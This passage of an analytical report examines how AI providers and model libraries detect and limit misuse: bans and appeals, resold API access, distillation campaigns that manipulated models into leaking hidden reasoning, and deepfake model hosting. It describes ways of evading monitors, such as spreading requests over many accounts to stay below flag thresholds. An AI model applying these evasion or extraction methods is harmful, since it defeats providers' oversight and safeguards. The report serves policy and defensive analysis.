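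OpenAI did not publish how long either group had used ChatGPT before the company acted, so these cases cannot show whether its monitoring is fast. Outsiders also cannot check much of the attribution because most of the prompts are private. Some caution about OpenAI's account is reasonable, since the company needs data centres and was a target of the second network. Still, the uploaded work report is strong evidence that the first group's comments were not ordinary political speech.

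Anthropic gave a clearer timeline for the Claude Code espionage campaign. It reported in November 2025 that it had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers had already broken into a small number of their targets. Ten days is quick for a complicated investigation, but it is long enough for an agent to do a great deal.

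### Bans and successful appeals

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
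| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic may have started to ban people on weaker evidence, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The totals also combine consumer accounts, business accounts and accounts in unsupported regions, so readers can learn little from them about API customers.

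The 42,000 overturned bans equal only 0.4% of all bans in the period, but the share of wrongful bans could be much higher because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. Many spammers would not bother to appeal, and neither would honest users who could easily switch to another service. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrongful. That estimate is probably too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

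A mistaken ban can lock a legitimate user out for days. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) ("Breaking: OpenAI starts mass account bans"), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "cyber abuse" over reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). OpenAI restored the account 11 days later, apologised, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. The same article collects complaints from 8 November 2026 about a wave of bans. Many came from people who had shared accounts or resold access, but some said they had done neither. OpenAI had not commented publicly on the wave at the time, so we cannot tell how many of those bans were mistakes.

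A ban can also affect colleagues who did nothing wrong. Anthropic sometimes pauses an entire organisation because of unusual activity, even when a member's own account is in good standing. That member can request a review, but Anthropic has warned that replies to appeals are taking longer than normal. A business that depends on the API should therefore keep copies of its prompts and project files elsewhere and have a second provider ready.

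### Monitoring without keeping the data

A law firm may not be able to let an outside company store its clients' secrets, even for 30 days. Zero-retention agreements address this problem, but the provider can then monitor use only with filters that run while it processes each request.

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that zero retention was too risky for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models, for which zero retention is unavailable by default. Channel Insider reports that Anthropic expected the change to be unpopular. Anthropic later gave eligible customers a temporary exemption for their internal business applications. While the exemption lasts, Anthropic presumably finds it harder to detect slow, scattered attacks through those customers' accounts.

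That August, OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. The customer stores the conversations on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated system looks for patterns across them. If the system finds one, OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the problem. The customer sees the full alert and can share the conversations if it wants to appeal.

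The two companies' positions are closer than the contrast suggests. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers after notifying them in writing. Anthropic has developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves conversations in the customer's own cloud and lets customers use their own encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on biological weapons or the use of stolen keys. Alerts go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

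Both designs require more of the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff its own alert queue. A large bank already has a security team that can do this, and its analysts can tell better than Anthropic's whether an employee had permission to run a test. A small medical practice may have nobody suitable. Some customers will also store conversations that nobody stored before, creating new records that thieves could steal and courts could demand.

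The arrangement works well when the customer is the victim, for example when someone has stolen its key. It is weaker when the customer is the abuser, because the customer controls the evidence and would be investigating itself. OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity of the problem, and could suspend the account on that basis. Both companies limit this risk by choosing who is eligible. That seems sensible, but it means large, well-known firms can get more privacy than an unknown start-up with equally sensitive data.

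Even under zero retention, OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags so that a person can review them.

### What an operator should measure

**Time to detection** runs from the first abusive request to the moment the provider stops the abuse. In the earlier example, an abuser who triggers the classifier on 5% of requests reaches five flags after about 100 requests. That takes five days at 20 requests a day, but only six minutes for an agent making 1,000 an hour. The provider should record both the number of requests that got through and the number of days that passed, and look at the slowest cases as well as the typical one. If it deletes logs after 30 days, it may not know when a longer campaign began and would then underestimate the time to detection.

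**The share of wrongful bans** is hard to estimate from appeals alone. A better method is to pick bans at random and give each to a second reviewer who does not know the first decision. If 30 out of 1,000 turn out to be wrong, the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%, assuming the second reviewers are right. The operator should repeat this for different languages, countries and professions, because an acceptable average can hide a high rate in one group, such as toxicologists. It should also track how long wrongly banned customers wait to regain access.

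**The share of traffic not monitored** is easy to underestimate because a company may run several monitoring systems with different gaps. For example, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that covers requests through OpenAI's Responses API but not its Chat Completions API, although other safety checks still apply there. The operator should list each model and route, including cloud resellers and zero-retention customers, and record for each whether anyone can look for patterns across requests. It should also report the unmonitored share separately for its strongest models, because leaving even 2% of all traffic unmonitored would be unacceptable if most of it went to the model best at finding software flaws.

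## Resold access and copying a model through its API

Counting flags by account works only if the provider knows who is using each account. Stolen keys, shared logins and resold access hide this, and let people the provider has refused or banned use the model through somebody else's account. Some of them only want answers, while others collect answers in bulk to train their own models.

### How requests lose their sender

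Requests made with a **stolen key** appear to come from a real customer, who may have passed an identity check. The provider's best clue is a sudden change in use, such as ten times the usual volume or requests from a new country, so a thief who uses the key sparingly may go undetected. Keys are also getting easier to find. AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, according to a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

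A **shared account** is a single login used by several people. A small office might do this innocently, while some sellers split one subscription among strangers. The provider has checked, at most, the person who opened the account. If one user breaks the rules, banning the account shuts out everyone who uses it.

A **reseller** forwards its customers' requests to the provider under its own accounts and passes back the answers. If it uses one key, the provider sees a single customer sending many requests on an unusually wide range of subjects. If it has many accounts, it can spread each buyer's requests across them. Suppose a buyer makes 1,000 requests and a classifier flags 50 of them. On the buyer's own account, those 50 flags would far exceed the threshold of five in the earlier example. If a reseller spreads the requests evenly over 500 accounts, each account gets only two of them, with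 an average of 0.1 flags, mixed in with other buyers' harmless requests.

### The resale market in 2026

*Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, a Lawfare investigation (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026), describes resellers in a Beijing office building who sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. About six of the building's 30 or so tenants are in this business, according to one occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

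Resale prices can be very low. A Korean column by 안 (2026) is headlined *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* ("China's token grey market... US AI sold at 10% of list price"). 字母榜 (2026), in *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* ("OpenAI offers Justin Sun an amnesty"), gives a range of 5% to 30% for access from "account pools", which are collections of accounts that sellers have stolen, found in leaks or bought during promotions. Payment does not always identify the buyer. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) describes how cryptocurrency helps the market run, although Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency and so has a reason to stress this.

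Even the larger figures on resold access give only a partial picture of the market's size. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Justin Sun's reselling platform b.ai passed two million users by early July and handled up to 18.7 billion tokens in a day, according to 字母榜. But b.ai also offers Chinese models and gave new users free credit, so its totals do not show how much American AI it resold.

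Some of this access ends up with attackers. On 24 November, the NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that cyberattacks using AI had risen markedly since September. It attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted by Martin). That wording does not separate the effect of open models from that of resellers. If providers cut off every reseller, some attackers would lose access to the strongest models, and many would switch to downloaded ones.

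Buyers take risks too. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study summarised by 字母榜, compared official APIs with unofficial resellers. Performance was up to 47% lower through the resellers, and 46% of checks on the model's identity failed. A buyer may therefore pay for GPT but get a cheaper model without GPT's safeguards. A second study, *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free services. Nine inserted malicious code into answers, 17 tried to steal decoy cloud passwords planted by the researchers, and one took cryptocurrency.

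### How distillation works

To distil one model (the teacher) into another (the student), a developer picks a skill, such as fixing software, and writes thousands of prompts that exercise it. The teacher answers them, and the developer trains the student to produce similar answers. The prompts determine which skills the student gains, as the US think tank CNAS (2026) points out. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer can use those grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of the outputs that score well.

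Companies often distill their own models, usually to make a smaller and cheaper version. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for systematic use of a model's outputs or reasoning without permission.

A student model can pick up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The provider's classifiers, account monitoring and bans are outside the model, so training on its outputs doesn't copy them. The student learns the teacher's trained refusals only if its training data includes examples of them. A developer who asks the teacher about programming gets few refusals and can delete those before training.

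The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that copies do not necessarily have the original's safety measures. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that copies are unlikely to keep them. The Forum's claim seems better supported, since a developer that distils a model can still add its own refusals and filters, and Anthropic's post includes no safety tests of the copies. If the developer publishes the weights, though, nobody can make later users keep those filters.

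### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed three campaigns to Chinese AI companies. Together the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company named by Anthropic | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; rewriting politically sensitive questions to suit Chinese censorship |
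| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and the use of software tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for under 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's launch. Google has described a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

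The operators in OpenAI's case from the summer had a narrower aim. They wanted the model's protected reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers, and they manipulated the model into reproducing some of it. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that low-level activity began on 1 July and that OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI disclosed this on 30 September. The 16,000 requests were attempts, and OpenAI's count does not show how many worked.

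Rate limits would have had almost no effect here. The July figures average about four requests per user over two days, fewer than many people send in a morning. Anthropic's figures average roughly 700 exchanges per account over a whole campaign.

### Linking accounts and sharing signals

Since each account may do very little, providers look for groups of accounts that behave like one customer. The accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and were active at coordinated times. A provider can also compare internet addresses, devices and the technical details sent with each request, then judge the group's activity as a whole. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

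Coincidence is a bigger problem than it may seem. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 100 chance of using the same payment service, a 1 in 50 chance of using the same kind of device and a 1 in 20 chance of keeping the same hours. If these are independent, one pair in 100,000 matches on all three:

- Pairs among a million accounts: 1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2 = about 500 billion
- Innocent pairs that match on everything: 500 billion ÷ 100,000 = about 5 million

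So the provider needs rarer signs, such as a shared card number or a large group that also asks for the same narrow skill. Even these signs can be innocent, since the staff of an ordinary company may share a card, an office network, working hours and a project.

OpenAI acts against linked accounts in groups. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes measures against the extraction of AI 'reasoning'") reports that this now affects thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, after a sharp rise over the summer. That figure is hard to interpret without an error rate. A reseller who expects bans will have spare accounts ready, but an honest firm caught in the same group probably won't.

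Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited these most. The stricter checks also affect legitimate applicants, whom providers usually want to help.

A reseller can spread its traffic over several model providers and cloud platforms, so each company may see only part of it. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and in some cases its partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI shared details of the July operation with the Frontier Model Forum, partly because it believed other companies' models had the same weakness. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that three US agencies also recommend such sharing. However, if one company wrongly flags a researcher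 and shares that information, the researcher could lose access to several models at once and might have to appeal to each company separately.

### Withholding the model's full reasoning

OpenAI shows users a summary of its models' reasoning and keeps the full text hidden. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes an experiment on whether this matters. A strong model worked through programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student, one on summaries of the reasoning and one on the full text, gave both a little reinforcement learning, and tested their hacking skills. 日本時事新聞 gives these scores:

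| Test | Reasoning allowed during the test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | About 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The student trained on full reasoning did clearly better than the one trained on summaries when both had plenty of room to reason. It did worse when they had little room, perhaps because it had learned to reason at length. This supports hiding the reasoning, but less strongly than the first two rows suggest. The student trained on summaries still scored 26% and 31%, though some of that may have come from its earlier training, so summaries probably slow copying without preventing it.

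OpenAI trains the model to recognise and decline attempts to extract its reasoning. It also runs classifiers on requests, answers and anything the model sends to outside software tools, since reasoning could leak there too. OpenAI ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if someone edits an earlier message.

OpenAI tested these defences with six AI models that acted as attackers and adjusted their approach as they went. Attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier question succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original September defences, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At those rates, 16,000 attempts would succeed about 8,600 times in September and 32 times in November. For the question in progress, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These large improvements may not come from the defences alone, because the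 model also changed. OpenAI also chose the attackers, so a patient human group might succeed more than 0.2% of the time.

Anthropic announced similar measures in October. It said they had cut the amount of reasoning people extract through its own platform by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while wrongly blocking under 0.1% of legitimate requests. It also admitted that it charges for requests it blocks. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's November document gives no rate of wrongful blocks.

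These defences also cause other problems for honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming a tool's output. With GPT-6.2, this can make OpenAI discard the reasoning that came after the edited text. The model then has to reason again, which takes extra time and money and can make the answer worse. Developers can avoid this by only adding to the end of a conversation or by using OpenAI's own tool for shortening it.

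O'Shei's more basic complaint, in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), is that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and that an agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it is going wrong. If customers cannot read it, a bad process may run longer. This reduces safety because customers are best placed to stop the agent. OpenAI can still read the full text, but it does not know what the customer told the agent to leave alone. Summaries help if they include the step where the agent went wrong.

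A provider could instead show reasoning that makes poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) tested a method that changes how a model chooses the words of its reasoning. On two sets of mathematics problems, student models learned much less from this text when the teacher's accuracy was held equal. But a customer who reads the reasoning to check an agent would be reading a doctored version. The three US agencies recommend changing responses only when the provider suspects malicious distillation. This would spare most customers, but one who was wrongly suspected might get worse responses and never find out.

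### Approval for access intermediaries

An access intermediary is a service that passes its own customers' requests directly to another company's model. Examples are model routers, which choose among many models for each request, and AI gateways, which give a business one connection to several providers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that since 20 November such services have needed OpenAI's review and approval. Using GPT for an app's own features does not by itself require approval.

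It will sometimes be hard to tell an exempt app from a router. A tax app that uses GPT to sort receipts is clearly exempt, but an app that consists mainly of a chat box and a menu of models looks much like a router, even if its owner calls it something else.

An approved intermediary must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and act on what it finds. It must also keep its enforcement consistent with that of other services, so a user banned from one service should not be able to continue on another. It can use the safety identifiers described earlier to show OpenAI which user is involved.

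Some businesses can meet these duties more easily than others. OpenRouter, which offers more than 300 models and which the payments company Stripe agreed to buy in August, is probably well placed to do so. The platform b.ai promoted anonymous payment and login, and an intermediary that does not know who its users are can do little to keep banned ones out. 字母榜 expects that b.ai will have to change a great deal or stop offering GPT.

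The sellers in the Beijing office building are unlikely to apply. The rule changes little for them, because OpenAI already had grounds to close accounts they had stolen or opened under false names. It mainly affects services that operate openly, whose customers now face checks closer to OpenAI's own. OpenAI can also close an unapproved router without first proving that somebody misused it.

### Revenue and competition

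All these measures also protect the providers' income. A reseller charging a tenth of the list price takes paying customers from them, and a distilled copy can compete with the original. 字母榜 argues that OpenAI chose to license intermediaries rather than eliminate them because licensing gives it lasting control, and that the cost of approval could protect large platforms from small ones. For example, an abuse investigator costing $100,000 a year would take less than 0.2% of revenue at OpenRouter, which earns over $50 million a year, but 20% at a start-up that earns $500,000.

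OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether a router may offer GPT, and routers make it easy to switch from GPT to Claude or Gemini. Published criteria and an outside body to hear appeals would make this power harder to abuse.

The ban on training rival models is harder to justify by safety alone. OpenAI says it is concerned that others will copy a model's abilities and release them without equivalent safeguards, but its rule also forbids a competing model with excellent safeguards. A rule aimed only at safety could allow distillation by anyone who met a safety standard. OpenAI would presumably reply that it cannot check what a competitor does with the copy. That objection is fair when the competitor is an anonymous group of accounts, but less so when it is a known company willing to accept an audit.

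Critics also see a double standard. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) notes that the US government calls it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on American models' outputs. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation through closed APIs a long-standing grey area. The research institute Ai2 trained its Olmo models partly on outputs from closed models, and Elon Musk's xAI has distilled from OpenAI's models.

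The providers' best answer to the charge of hypocrisy is that API customers accepted terms that forbid distillation. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, likewise describes the distillation campaigns as contractual violations. This answer will not satisfy writers whose books went into training data, because they accepted no terms. But even if the charge is right, a copied model without safeguards is no safer, so the charge is a better argument against harsh penalties for distillation than against technical defences.

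### Evidence against the named companies

Anthropic said it identified the three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from partners. It matched some details to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with that company's published product plans. These methods are sensible, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying data. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but gave no technical evidence and told Johnson that it was withholding more "for security reasons". It also said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

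The warning from the three US agencies, which covered six Chinese companies, makes the claims somewhat more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on what the providers told them. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, for instance, already supported stricter controls on chip exports and cites the campaigns as a reason for them.

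A provider can close a group of accounts based on their pattern of requests and false details, without knowing who is behind them. OpenAI also wants legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign groups that extract capabilities from American models. For sanctions, it is very important to know who is responsible, and private logs that only the accuser has examined are a weak basis for punishing a company.

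## What a model library can control before and after download

People can download an open model from a library, often without giving a name, whereas copying a hosted model through its API takes thousands of accounts and produces only an imitation. The library usually did not build the model and cannot control how people use it after downloading it. It can control who may upload models, how easily visitors find each one and how much work they must do to use it.

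### The GPT-4chan case

In the summer of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher, fine-tuned the open language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board notorious for far-right hate. He then ran a chatbot based on the resulting model, GPT-4chan, on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times before he shut it off.

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes what happened when Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face. Visitors could download it with one click or type into a demo on its page. A graduate student gave the demo some harmless tweets to continue. One reply was only a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Several prominent researchers argued that the model had already done harm or was very likely to.

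Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment but that the model could stay online on certain conditions. Kilcher would have to add warnings about its limitations and switch off the demo and one-click deployment, which sets up a model on a rented cloud server. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case, and its staff kept discussing it until they decided to block all access to the model.

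Delangue's first plan would have deterred visitors who wanted to see something shocking, but it would have done little to stop anyone who wanted to repeat Kilcher's stunt, which takes the file and some programming. The full block stopped both groups from getting the model from Hugging Face, though not from using copies they already had. It also shut out researchers who might have used the model to build hate speech detectors, and one user complained that "a model is a tool". Gated access, with each person approved individually, would have served those researchers better.

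### Rules for uploaders

Hugging Face published a content policy two months later, but it had no rules for judging models until June 2023. Those rules required staff to consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

A library could check every model before publishing it. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues, 2024) found that Hugging Face did not require a review of the model or its uploader first. The site held about 371,000 models in October 2023, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* now lists over three million. The increase averages roughly 2,500 models a day. Reviewing each new model's description for 15 minutes would take 625 hours a day, or about 78 people working eight hours each. Hugging Face, valued at $4.5 billion, could probably afford this, but testing what each model does would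 take far longer.

Hugging Face requires uploaders to take appropriate steps, before uploading, to minimise the risk that people could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The rules are dated April 2025, and ConductAtlas' archived copy, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, shows them unchanged in October 2026. The requirement gives Hugging Face grounds to act against a careless uploader, but a malicious one will ignore it.

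Libraries also differ in what they forbid, most clearly in their rules on sexual images of real people. GitHub, a software-sharing site that also holds many AI models, looks at purpose. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects that are designed to make such images without consent, or that encourage or support making them. Staff judge a project in context, including its configuration, marketing, instructions and the sites it links to. GitHub therefore accepts an ordinary image generator, but not if it comes with a guide to undressing people in photographs. An uploader can get around this kind of rule by writing a bland description and putting the guide elsewhere.

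Civitai, which specialises in image models, used to regulate what people could see on its site. Example images of real people had to be modest, but the rule did not limit what the models themselves could generate. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to recreate a real person's likeness. The ban is easier to apply because staff only need to know whom a model depicts, but it also removes harmless models, such as one for caricatures of a president.

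### Gates

On Hugging Face, a model's author can restrict access to its files. Users must then log in and agree to share their username and email address, and the author may ask for more information. The author can choose automatic or manual approval. With automatic approval, users get the files immediately, as Hugging Face explains for datasets, which have the same two settings. With manual approval, the author decides on each request. Hugging Face says that a rejected user cannot ask again and that the author can withdraw anyone's access at any time.

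Automatic approval of access requests deters people who do not want to create an account or leave a trace. It is almost useless against anyone else, because an email address is easy to invent, but it gives the model's author a way to warn users about a fault. Manual approval can also stop strangers who give no plausible reason for wanting the model, provided the author has time to read the requests and can tell a real laboratory from an invented one.

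Few downloads pass through either kind of gate. Longpre and colleagues had people check the access rules of 2,875 models that had each been among the 200 most downloaded in some week since June 2020. In 2025, models that only asked users to accept conditions received 2.4% of this group's downloads, and models that also asked for information received 1.2%. Gated models may make up a larger share of widely used models than of downloads, because gates put people off and some of them will download an ungated copy from another page. The figures do not separate automatic from manual approval.

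When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible, asking the author to gate it or make it private, or disabling access, according to the company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*.

### Demos, search results and age labels

A library can switch off a model's demo and one-click deployment while leaving the files in place. This stops people who cannot install software or won't make the effort. Gorwa and Veale consider it a fairly limited response, because other services can run the model just as easily and many of the worst uses involve large-scale automation. It was better suited to stopping curious visitors to GPT-4chan than it would be to stopping a spammer.

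Hugging Face also hosts apps, called Spaces, that run models for visitors. Because these apps run on its computers, Hugging Face has something like an API provider's power over them. In *Illegal or restricted content*, Hugging Face staff member no-mad told the owner of a Space that several people had reported the material users were uploading there. The staff member asked the owner to add guardrails and suggested not storing all the resulting pictures.

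Lowering a model in search results keeps people from coming across it by accident, but anyone with a direct link can still open its page. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) records that Hugging Face's current policy allows this. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often Hugging Face does it, because a low ranking looks the same whether staff caused it or the model is unpopular.

The age label is the weakest of these controls. According to ConductAtlas, an author can tag a model "not for all audiences", and visitors then see a warning that they can click through. The warning helps people avoid opening unsuitable content by accident, for example at work, but it does not keep children out.

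### Takedown

Taking a model down stops new downloads from that page. Hugging Face can also suspend or close the uploader's account. The uploader can complain by email or go to a certified dispute body outside the company.

A library that waits for complaints will leave some harmful models up for a long time. In July 2025 Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported on models for making sexual images of female celebrities, one of which had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. After the journalists sent a list of links, Hugging Face removed only some of the models. It had not banned the most prolific uploaders, whose pages held many more such models.

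Libraries also remove models they should probably keep. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. It cited a licence on one of the model's components that banned political activities, and later said the removal request had come from the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would treat such a model as legitimate satire. GitHub had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the projects worldwide.

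### Malicious files

Unlike the controls above, scanning protects the person who downloads the model. Files in older formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain harmful code that runs as soon as the user opens them.

A scanner reads the instructions in a model file without running them and looks for functions that no model needs, such as one that runs system commands. The security company Protect AI scans files this way for Hugging Face, and users can see the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Scanning catches careless attackers and known tricks, but it may miss a command hidden in a new way, and users can ignore a warning.

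The safetensors format is a better defence because it holds only plain data, consisting of a list of each weight block's name, shape and position, followed by the weights themselves. Some models still need a separate file of Python code to run, and that code can be malicious even when the weights file is safe. The format also does not restrict what the model does when it runs, so a safetensors file with no malicious code could still contain a harmful model such as GPT-4chan.

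### Counting deepfake models

The best measurements of harmful models in libraries concern deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai by December 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times in about two years.

Four-fifths of these models were LoRAs. A LoRA is a small file of extra weights that a user loads alongside a large image model, and these ones made the model draw a particular person. Making one required as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

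The average model had about 430 downloads. Downloads don't measure how many fake images people made, since someone may download a model and never use it, or use it a thousand times. Not all the images were sexual, either. Only 46 models had the tag "nsfw" (not safe for work), although almost 5,000 had the tag "sexy". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders hid the purpose of their models to stay within Civitai's rules.

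They also labelled by hand a sample of popular models from two families, Stable Diffusion and Flux:

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion models checked | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Made to depict a real person | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux models checked | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Made to depict a real person | 186 (14.5%) | 1,085 (35%) |

About 96% of the models that depicted a real person depicted a woman, and none of their descriptions mentioned the woman's consent. Hugging Face had far fewer such models, perhaps because its policy at the time forbade content published without the explicit consent of the people shown. But Civitai also had better tools for browsing images, which probably attracted the people who uploaded these models.

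A small group did most of the uploading. Of the 2,804 people who had posted a celebrity model, 1,397 had posted only one. The other half had posted 96% of the models, including 975 from a single user. Suspending the busiest accounts would have achieved much more than removing models one by one, at least until the owners opened new accounts.

Civitai was stricter about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material. A library can evidently enforce a rule when it looks for violations itself. However, the researchers identified models by their names and descriptions, so they would have missed any whose uploader had disguised its purpose.

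### After Civitai's ban

Civitai announced its ban on likeness models under pressure from payment companies. It then deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to data from University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai gave uploaders a short time before the deletions, and that volunteers organised on Discord, downloaded what they could and re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, using software that transferred them in batches.

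On Hugging Face the models had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity's name. The volunteers built a separate website where visitors could enter a model's old name, old address or hash (digital fingerprint) and get a link to the copy. This made controls based on search rankings or model names ineffective.

Civitai could also have given other libraries the hashes of every file it deleted, so that Hugging Face could recognise exact copies at upload. Uploaders would soon have learned to alter each file slightly, which changes its hash, but doing so would have added work for the volunteers and broken their own search by hash.

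Words in a model's description are a much poorer guide to whether the model is meant for abuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a search of Civitai and Hugging Face for terms people use for abusive models returned over 29,000 results. The terms included "undress", but also "realistic" and "girl", which describe many harmless image models.

It is also unclear whether Hugging Face thought the copies broke its rules. The company bans sexual content created without explicit consent, and Transformer considered the copies a clear breach. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned models of real people, which produce sexual images only if someone asks for them. Hugging Face could settle the question by adopting Civitai's rule.

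Some of the trade moved to places with no rules. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracked how often people on 4chan shared links to such tools and found a brief spike in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's announcement. The timing suggests that Civitai's users had gone looking elsewhere. The reason the spike faded is less clear, since those users may have found what they wanted or given up.

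In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed a 4chan board where people request fake nude images of real people. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected links to 4,216 working models. The publishers described 1,451 of these models as sexual, and nearly all of those came from one archive of deleted models. Civitai or Hugging Face had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, yet people could still download them.

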